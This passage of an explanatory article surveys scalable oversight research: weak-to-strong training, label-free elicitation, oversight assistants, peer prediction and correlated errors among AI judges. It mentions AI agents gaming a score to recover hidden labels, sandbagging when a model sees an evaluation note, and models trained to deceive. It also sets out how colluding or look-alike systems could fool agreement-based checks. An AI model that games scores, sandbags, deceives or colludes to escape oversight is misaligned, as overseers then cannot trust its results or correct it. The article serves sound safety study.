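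share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60 percent, a ceiling of 90 percent and a student at 81 percent, the share is (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 21/30 = 0.7. A share of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor. A share of 1 means it has reached the ceiling, where it would still get 10 percent of the answers wrong in this example.

Someone has to supply correct labels to establish the ceiling in the third step and to measure the accuracy of the supervisor and the student. On a task that nobody can grade, developers could still train a student this way, but they could not measure how much of the gap it had recovered.

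Burns and colleagues tried three families of tasks, using models related to GPT-4:

| Task | Share recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-option language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence |
| Chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
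| Predicting which chatbot response people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the responses, without the ratings |

The third family is the most directly relevant to oversight because it is the task that reward models perform, and it had the worst results.

On the language questions, the researchers added a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. In chess, results improved when the small model trained a slightly larger one, which then trained an even larger one. The same chain made little difference on the language questions and none on the chatbot preferences.

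Students did learn some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the two models were far apart in capability, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the peak would have produced a more accurate student, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a mathematical account in which the student's gain roughly equals its disagreement with the supervisor. People can measure disagreement without knowing any correct answers, but disagreement alone can't replace the ceiling because it doesn't show which model is right. Suppose the models disagree on 31 percent of two-option questions. If the student is right on 26 of those 31 percentage points and the supervisor on the other 5, the student is 21 points more accurate. If the reverse is true, the student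 is 21 points less accurate, but the disagreement is the same. To rule out the second case, the theory needs assumptions about what the student has already learned.

### Why people may be harder to surpass than small models

Burns and colleagues point out that their experiments may be easier than the real problem, partly because a superhuman system trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people will say. Their large models had no comparable practice at predicting what small models would say, and larger students repeated their supervisors' errors less often. Imitating human supervisors could be much easier to learn.

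The other is that the large models had probably read similar questions, with answers, during their original training. Nobody has written down the answers to superhuman questions, and a system that had worked them out itself might represent them in a form that is harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues tried a version without this advantage, using an image model that had learned from unlabelled pictures. They then trained it on labels from AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier, and it still did considerably better than AlexNet. This is some evidence that elicitation can work on knowledge a model never saw people express, though people can recognise the objects in photographs.

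### Weak-to-strong training in 2025 and 2026

Later work has confirmed the effect but found it fragile. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the student often ended up worse than its supervisors when the data differed systematically from the models' earlier data. Their remedy uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. It beat the alternatives by over 30 percent on the shifted data. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, to decide which weak labels to trust.

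The amount of data matters too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports a toy experiment in which a student with 75 labelled examples fitted every label and did about as well as its supervisor on new cases, while a student with 2,000 examples did better than the supervisor. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that further training on weak labels can do harm. The results probably differ because a supervisor's random errors average out, while the student can learn errors that follow a pattern.

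The highest scores so far come from AI agents that did the research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on better training methods. The student, which had about eight times as many parameters as its supervisor, again had to predict which chatbot responses people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

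This is less impressive than it sounds because the agents, though they couldn't see the correct labels, could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score calculated from those labels. Some agents recovered the labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Even the agents that didn't do this used the scores to choose their methods, and nobody would have the correct labels needed to calculate such scores on a superhuman task.

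The methods also did not always work in new settings. The best one worked on maths and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it. But when the researchers adapted another leading method to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system, it raised the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they did not elicit the larger model's preferences properly. That is plausible, but it would mean that a method intended to elicit a model's knowledge still depends on solving part of the elicitation problem first.

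### Weak critics

A supervisor who can't label an answer correctly may still be able to make a useful comment on it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic might only point out a missing condition or a boundary case that needs checking, so it doesn't have to find every error or have the solution. Unlike in recursive critique, nobody else has to judge the comments, because the strong model decides what to do with them.

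| Task | One attempt, without → with critic | At least one of 16 attempts correct, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 50.5% → 52.0% | 83.8% → 90.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6% → 72.1% | 77.8% → 90.8% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 71.7% → 75.0% | 86.7% → 90.0% |

The critic could solve only 40 percent of the AIME problems itself, but it still helped a model that could solve 72 percent. With one attempt, though, the model solved only two more problems out of 60. The results in the right-hand column also depend on someone being able to pick out the correct answer from 16.

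Some of the improvement may come from revising and have little to do with the critic. Jin and colleagues reran the science and instruction tasks, choosing critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one wherever such critiques existed. On the science questions, the 16-attempt score fell to 83.3 percent, slightly below the score without a critic. On the instruction task, it was still 88.0 percent, so most of the gain remained.

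They then trained strong models to answer as they would if given a good critique. Average accuracy rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent on instructions and from 38.2 to 42.7 percent on science questions. These are the best results from any point in training, and by the end the science score had dropped back to 39.3 percent. Jin and colleagues present the method as suited to settings where reliable labels may be unavailable, but its current form needs those labels because the training used a critique only if the revised answer was correct.

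In a 2025 study of weak-to-strong training, strong models behaved well on prompts their supervisor knew about but remained misaligned on others. An overseer who tested only familiar prompts would have missed the misalignment.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Weak-to-strong training uses labels on hard problems, even though many will be wrong. In easy-to-hard generalisation, people label only the problems they can solve reliably, hoping that what the system learns from them carries over to the hard ones.

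Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried this on competition maths problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They used correct solutions for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Models trained on easy solutions often do poorly on hard problems, so the researchers also trained an evaluator to judge whether solutions to easy problems, and the individual steps in them, were correct. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than finding one, so the ability to judge might carry over better to hard problems.

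A model then wrote many solutions to each harder problem, and the evaluator scored them. Each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by its score, and the answer with the highest total won. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the larger of the researchers' two models solved 52.5 percent of a test set covering all five levels. An unweighted vote among 256 solutions got at most 46.0 percent. A smaller model trained with the evaluator's scores as its reward did better than versions trained on correct solutions or final answers from all five levels. Current models can solve these problems easily, but the result showed that an evaluator could be useful on problems harder than any in its labelled training data.

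The evaluator probably worked on hard competition problems because they consist largely of familiar steps. An evaluator that can recognise a mistake in algebra at level 3 can often recognise one at level 5, where there are more chances to make it. But a plan for detecting deception in a superhuman system may have no easy version that requires the same judgement. An evaluator could also turn out to be a human simulator, and good results on easy problems would not reveal this.

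### Searching a model's activations for truth

People can also try to elicit knowledge without labels of any kind. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced a way to do this in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the rule that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. Consistency checks apply that rule to a model's answers, whereas *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) applies it to the model's activations:

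1. Researchers take many yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. They run both versions through the model and record its activations.
3. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the search would mostly pick up the difference between the two words.
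4. They look for a weighted sum of the activations that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

The search chooses the weights that make the following loss as small as possible on average:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and a contradictory 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13.

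The loss stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ swap places, so the search sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Researchers often use an answer key to find out. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that the method trains without labels but that researchers use labels to measure its accuracy. A weak supervisor might be good enough to identify the true group. One method the Anthropic agents found, which recovered 93 percent of the gap, labels the groups true and false in whichever way agrees with more of the weak labels.

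A more serious problem is that other properties besides truth also reverse when "Yes" becomes "No". Suppose each question comes with the opinion of some character. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the character would say yes, and the reverse when the character would say no, the loss is exactly zero, however often the character is wrong. Assigning the values by what a typical person would believe also gives a loss of zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the method does not specifically search for knowledge, and shows in experiments that it can find other features instead.

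*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and adjusting each cluster separately, so that an irrelevant feature is less likely to dominate. This helps with features that show up as clusters, but the search still has no way to identify truth.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a different property. If a set of labels follows a concept the model has already learned, the model should be able to guess any one of them from the rest. For example, someone who sees many maths solutions marked right or wrong, and who understands maths, can guess how the next one will be marked. The method searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

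score = α × (sum over all labels of log P(this label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictions)

P is the probability the model gives a label, and α sets how much predictability counts. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 90 percent, the logarithms add up to −0.42. At 50 percent each, they add up to −2.77. The contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. Without the part that covers contradictions, the search could give every example the same label, which is very easy to predict.

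Nobody can try every combination of labels, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds others one at a time. It chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given those already in place, fixes any contradictions, and usually keeps the result only if the score improves. It can also change earlier labels. The researchers then train the model on the labels.

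The table compares the accuracy of this method with contrast-consistent search and with training on labels from outside the model:

| Task | Labels that predict one another | Contrast-consistent search | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% (answer key) |
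| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% (human raters) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | not reported | 80.5% (answer key) |

The last task was included because language models are much better at it than people. Five people who tried it averaged 60 percent, so their labels would have been unreliable, and the model reached 80 percent without them. Elicitation therefore recovered an ability that human labels could not, although the five people worked individually and so didn't represent humanity's combined efforts.

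Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for a version of Claude Sonnet 4. The resulting assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. These scores came from another reward model, so they measure how well each assistant met an existing standard and don't establish whether either would be right on questions beyond it.

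The method did no better than guessing on a task designed to defeat it. The researchers made up a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method failed because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem involves the sun. Elicitation without labels finds the model's most natural interpretation of a question, so people who mean something unusual by "safe" or "helpful" still have to explain it.

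Another experiment by Wen, Ankner and colleagues suggests a subtler risk. They added random errors to a set of correct labels until it was only as accurate as the labels their search had found. A model did worse with this set than with the search's labels. They suspect that the search's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, the errors in those labels fit that understanding too, and a consistent false belief could produce labels that predict one another very well.

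### When something else is more prominent than truth

The standard tests of these methods may be too easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests for several label-free and easy-to-hard methods. They did not run the full search for labels that predict one another, but they included a related method that uses less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

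The experiment used maths solutions, some of which were randomly given a distracting feature. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. The harm seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model, with an opinion being more prominent than punctuation.

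In another test, the methods had to classify claims by politicians and commentators as true or false. Nearly all of them produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. The researchers could tell because they had answer keys for both. Someone without those keys might have mistaken the two neat groups for true and false claims.

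A second difficulty is that real data are often lopsided. An overseer looking for malicious computer commands may have thousands of harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a harmless sequence of commands above a malicious one, where guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99 percent of the examples were harmless, no label-free method scored above 0.75. An easy-to-hard method that learned only from simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87, but it scored 0.67 with a smaller language model.

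The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but all the methods tested were about equally confident about both. This is worrying because people might ask a superhuman system a question that it can't answer either, get a confident reply, and assume they had elicited knowledge.

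Combining several label-free detectors, or adding easy labelled examples, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures could go unnoticed in real use, because nobody would have the labels needed to detect them. For example, a method might sort research proposals by how closely they resemble work that experts have praised.

### Understanding how the system gets its answer

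Another option is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network's computation into steps a person can follow. If it succeeded, people could look for where the system represents an answer instead of hoping that training or a search would find it.

In one early success, researchers explained how a very small network adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network had learned a method based on trigonometry. Once the researchers had written the method down, they could use ordinary mathematics to confirm that it gives the right sums.

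Burden points out that this last step may not be available for a superhuman system. People might have a complete explanation of its algorithm and still be unable to tell whether the algorithm is correct or appropriate. Suppose a system's sea level forecast depends on a rule that ice cliffs collapse much faster once they pass a certain height. Glaciologists could understand the rule perfectly and still have no way to check it before such a collapse happens. Knowing how the system reached its forecast would help them decide what to investigate, but it wouldn't establish whether the forecast was right.

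Burden's objection is strongest against using interpretability to judge whether an answer is true. Judging whether it is honest may be easier. If people could trace the forecast to a model of the ice, they would have reason to think the system was reporting its actual estimate. If they traced it to a prediction of what the reader wanted to hear, they would know not to rely on it. They could draw either conclusion without knowing how far the sea will rise.

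This still requires trustworthy explanations of systems far larger than any that researchers have fully explained. Burden describes the work as laborious and its automation as a long way off, although that was in 2024. Automated methods would also require people to judge explanations that another AI system has written.

### Training a model to answer questions about another model

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper that introduced contrast-consistent search, proposes a way to check such explanations by experiment. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an "oversight assistant", an AI model that specialises in answering questions about another model. Someone might ask it whether the other model has a goal it would not disclose, or when that model deliberately does worse than it could (sandbagging).

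The assistant would turn each question into a short computer program that runs an experiment. In Steinhardt's example about sandbagging, the program takes a description of a type of task and does the following:

1. It has a language model write 20 tasks that fit the description.
2. It gives each task to the model under study twice, once with a note saying that this is a safety evaluation and once without.
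3. Another model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower when the note is there.

The assistant's job is to find types of task for which the answer is yes. It would learn this from a very large number of experiments in which it predicts some of a program's results from the others. Running the program gives the correct results, so nobody has to label the data. Steinhardt argues that training data of this kind "can never be 'wrong'".

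The plan avoids much of Burden's objection because it replaces a question about an algorithm with one about behaviour. People may not understand why a model does worse when it sees the note, but they can run the program and see that it does. The plan also restores the gap in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it. Finding the one type of task in a million that triggers sandbagging could take a superhuman investigator, but people can confirm the finding with 40 replies and some arithmetic.

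A program's result can be correct but misleading. Suppose ratings vary randomly by about 2 points from one reply to the next. With 20 replies in each group, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 1.5 points for about 9 in every 1,000 harmless types of task. An assistant that searched thousands of types would find many such differences, so people should repeat the experiment with new tasks before believing the result. The experiment could also miss a real problem, because a model that recognises a test without being told would do equally badly with and without the note.

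The program also needs a model that can rate the replies. The rater can be imperfect, because errors it makes equally in both groups largely cancel out. But it has to detect when a reply gets worse. If the model under study gave a brilliant safety plan without the note and a subtly flawed one with it, a rater that couldn't distinguish the two would rate them the same.

Steinhardt hypothesizes that such programs can express any well-defined question about overseeing a model. That may be right for questions about what the model does, and the plan includes staged tests that should show fairly early whether an assistant can learn to answer them. But experiments on the model that wrote a safety plan can't show whether it would work on systems that nobody has built yet, because that depends partly on those systems.

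## Combining partial experts and independent AI systems

People who study one AI system closely still depend on the information it can provide. They can also combine weak evidence from many sources and hope to learn more than any single source could tell them. Some sources are people, such as a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but is sure that the problem isn't the heart. Others are AI systems, whose answers people can compare when nobody knows the correct answer.

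### Experts who can only rule things out

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use remarks like the cardiologist's to measure a system's accuracy. Suppose a question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The method works as follows:

1. For each question, people pick one of the K specialists at random and ask whether the answer lies in that specialist's field.
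2. If the specialist says yes, people have the correct answer and can use it in the ordinary way.
3. If the specialist says no, people record that option as excluded.
4. People count how often the AI system chose the excluded option.

Let A be the system's accuracy. When the system is right, it can't have chosen the excluded option, because that option is wrong. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options. The excluded option is equally likely to be any of these, so the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). The system therefore chooses the excluded option at the rate

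r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

If there are four options and the system chooses the excluded one 10 percent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70 percent. Nobody needs to know the right answer to any of the questions.

An exclusion is less informative than an answer. In this example, people need about 3.9 exclusions to match the precision of one known answer. With 16 options and a system that is right 20 percent of the time, they need about 71.

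The formula also depends on people choosing the specialist at random. If specialists could exclude any option they liked, they might name only absurd ones. The system would never choose those, so the formula would put its accuracy at 100 percent.

The formula also assumes that the specialists' exclusions are correct. Suppose that 5 percent of them reject the correct answer, perhaps because some heart conditions are unlike any the cardiologist has seen. A perfect system would choose the excluded option in exactly those cases, and the formula would estimate its accuracy at 85 percent. Such errors distort the estimate most when the system knows more than the specialists.

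A more basic limit is that the method does not help with tasks beyond everyone combined. If every specialist can judge their own option correctly, the K specialists can answer the question together, since K − 1 correct exclusions leave only one option. The method is still useful for tasks beyond any single expert, and it saves people from consulting the whole panel on every question.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on benchmarks with known answers. They generated the exclusions from those answers, so no real specialists took part. On medical exam questions with four options, 300 exclusions gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7 percent over three runs for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, which matched the figure from the full answer key. On a benchmark with ten options, the average estimate was 77 percent, close to the actual 78, but single runs were typically off by far more.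 Estimates that combined exclusions with a few hundred known answers varied less.

Yin and colleagues also used exclusions as a training signal. Two automated methods searched for better workflows (sequences of prompts and steps for a language model to follow) and kept those that scored well on exclusions. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on science, maths and medical questions. But the team tried both the raw score and the corrected one and reported whichever did better. On the science questions, one method reached 47.2 percent with the raw score and 42.4 percent with the corrected one, even though the correction can't change which of two workflows ranks higher on the same data. Chance probably explains much of that gap, since the search used only 88 questions to compare workflows.

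The method needs a list of options that includes the right one. Some open-ended problems can be put in this form. For example, the engineers responsible for each part of a service can confirm that a bug isn't in theirs. A safety plan is harder to put in this form, because nobody can list all the ways it might fail and find a specialist for each.

### Scoring answers by what they reveal about other answers

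If no specialist can rule anything out, people can still compare what several AI systems say. One way is peer prediction, which economists proposed in 2005 for collecting honest feedback. It rewards an answer only if it helps someone predict another answer, so systems can't earn rewards by always saying "yes", as they could if people simply rewarded agreement.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Two systems answer the same question separately. A third model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely the second system's answer is, first without seeing the first system's answer and then after reading it. The first system's score is

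log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer)

Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct and that each system is right 80 percent of the time, with unrelated errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. The third model starts at 50 percent for each answer and moves to 68 percent for the one it has just read. With natural logarithms, the first system's average score is

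0.68 × log(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × log(0.32/0.5) ≈ 0.07

If the first system answered at random while the third model expected honest answers, it would average −0.07. If it reversed every answer, it would average −0.21. The first system therefore does better by answering honestly, even though nobody has checked any answer.

The general theorem assumes that all the models share the same beliefs about how the systems' answers are related. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, meaning that no system can gain by changing its strategy alone, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues show that this holds approximately for models with different beliefs, if there are many of them and they are a representative sample.

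In their main experiment, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the third model had only 0.135 billion parameters, and it worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

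A weak third model may even be an advantage. If it can't work out the answer itself, it has to rely on what the first system tells it, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction and costs the first system more. With stronger third models the method sometimes failed outright. In a test of how well the scores tracked correctness, the correlation was 0.19 with a third model of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so higher-scoring answers were then slightly more likely to be wrong. (Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong result tend to be low, but that doesn't explain a negative one.)

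The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method seems to work best in fields where people already have good ways to check answers.

### Asking whether two answers have the same source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler test that needs no probabilities from the model. They show a language model two texts, such as two summaries, and ask whether both describe the same original document. Some pairs do, and others are random mixtures. The score is

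share of real pairs recognised + share of mixed pairs recognised − 1

A model that recognises 90 percent of the real pairs and 80 percent of the mixed ones gives a score of 0.7. If a system wrote the same summary for every document, real and mixed pairs would look alike and the score would be zero. The theory behind the test is that a system can't increase the information its answer shares with another system's by distorting what it knows.

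The researchers told each copy of a model either to do a task faithfully, to distort the content or to make little effort, and repeated this for ten kinds of text. They then measured how often a pair of faithful answers scored higher than a pair with one bad answer. Guessing would give 50 percent. The rate was between 70 and 77 percent for translations and summaries, but only 54 percent for reviews of scientific papers, the closest of these tasks to judging a research proposal.

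The scores were fairly robust to tricks such as capitalizing letters or inserting repeated patterns. On one set of summaries, the detection rate stayed above 70 percent under all four tricks tested. When asked directly which summary was better, the same model reached 54 to 67 percent, even when given the source text.

However, Robertson and Koyejo stress that the method measures information shared with other systems, not correctness. News summaries that included an invented conspiracy theory scored 0.62 on average, almost as high as the 0.64 for summaries written by people. A summary can contain many true details from the article and still draw a false conclusion from them. Robertson and Koyejo also did not test a system that deliberately fills its answer with details other systems are likely to mention, whether or not those details are useful.

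### When judges make the same mistakes

Agreement between systems is good evidence only if their errors are unrelated. AI systems learn from much the same text by similar methods, so their errors often overlap.

Suppose three judges each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and get 80 right. In one case, their errors are unrelated. In the other, all three are wrong on the same 15 questions, and each is also wrong on five that the other two get right.

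| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote is right | 90% | 85% |
| All three agree | 52% | 85% |
| All three are wrong, when they agree | 1.5% | 18% |

A single judge is wrong 20 percent of the time. When judges' errors are unrelated, a unanimous answer is wrong only 1.5 percent of the time, but when their errors are shared, unanimity barely lowers the error rate. Judges also agree much more often when their errors are shared, so a high rate of agreement can be a sign of shared errors.

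A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

In the example with shared errors, ρ is about 0.69, so the three judges are worth 1.3 independent judges. Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6.

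The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. Weighting the votes more cleverly hardly helped, even when the weights came from the correct answers. This study counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But Kohli found about the same loss of independence when the models compared chatbot responses.

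A panel's vote can miss the right answer even when one of its members gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority vote was right on far fewer.

Shared errors also bias judges towards models like themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions even if their errors are unrelated. In its simplest form, the measure is

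(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

If the two models overlap on 91 percent of questions, the result is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also accounts for the models' confidence and whether they give the same wrong answer.

Nine models then judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Using a judge from another company doesn't necessarily remove this bias, because models from different companies can also be similar.

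Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, though they caution that these are correlations and that they did not establish the cause. If the trend continues, AI judges will become less independent just as people come to rely on them more.

### Collusion and empty agreement

Systems can also agree because they are rewarded for agreeing. Suppose every system in a peer prediction scheme always answers "yes". The third model can predict each answer before reading any of the others, so every score is zero. The systems would score higher if they all answered honestly, but no system can raise its score by becoming honest alone, because its answer still wouldn't help predict the others. Training could get stuck there even though the theorem guarantees that a better equilibrium exists.

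Another kind of agreement scores higher than honesty. Suppose the true answers are hard to determine, so honest systems agree only 68 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. If both systems instead report what human experts would conclude, and both can predict this perfectly, they always agree. If the third model can't predict the experts but has learned that the systems match, each system scores log(1/0.5), or 0.69, about ten times the honest score. The theorem doesn't exclude this because it covers only ways a system might alter its own private answer, not answers based on some other signal the systems share.

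Systems could reach such an arrangement without communicating. Copies of one model might settle on it separately because they reason alike.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only a system that deceives alone. They tested groups of four copies of a model, with some told to deceive. With a third model of 7 billion parameters, one deceiver among four scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller third model, the honest copies usually kept their advantage unless three of the four were deceiving. Even then, a deceiver tended to score higher if it switched to honesty. That is encouraging, but these models were following instructions to deceive and did not plan together.

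### Different systems, separate evidence and known answers

The most obvious remedy is to use systems that differ from each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than people expect. If two overseers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

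p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two overseers each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8 percent of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each overseer's error rate reduces it to 4.2 percent, so here improving accuracy helps more than lowering the correlation.

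Their data show a similar pattern across pairs drawn from 15 models, which they compared using detectors that read each model's internal activity. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of detector, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Models from different companies are not necessarily independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

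Consistency checks can reveal some shared errors, such as when two overseers both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. On three sets of claims, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions like this were enough to prove that at least 2 to 11 percent were false. But these checks can't detect false beliefs that both overseers hold consistently. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, nobody can put an upper limit below 100 percent on the share of jointly accepted claims that are false.

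Giving AI systems separate evidence may do more to prevent shared errors than using separate systems. In the peer prediction experiments, the systems all saw the same question or document. For a sea level forecast, people could give one system only satellite measurements of the ice and another only records of past sea levels. An error in the satellite data would mislead only one of them, so their agreement would be stronger evidence that the forecast was right. The systems could still share a mistaken theory of how ice sheets collapse, learned from the same scientific papers.

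People can also mix in questions whose answers they know. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are hidden checks. An honest system that is right 80 percent of the time will get about 40 of them right, while a system that coordinates with others on something unrelated to the truth will get about 25. The difference is easy to see, as long as the systems can't recognise the checks. But systems that report what human experts would conclude will pass, as the human simulator would.

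Known answers are also expensive, and AI judges can replace only some of them. Kohli cites a 2025 theorem by Dorner and colleagues about using an AI judge to estimate another model's accuracy. If the judge is no more capable than the model, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of known answers needed by more than half. If evaluating a system more capable than every available judge took 1,000 known answers without a judge, it would still take at least 500 with one.

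Lessons from questions with known answers may not carry over to other questions either. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two overseers had both accepted. When the new claims came from the same dataset as the training examples, the detector ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82 percent of the time. On unfamiliar datasets, this fell to between 64 and 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.
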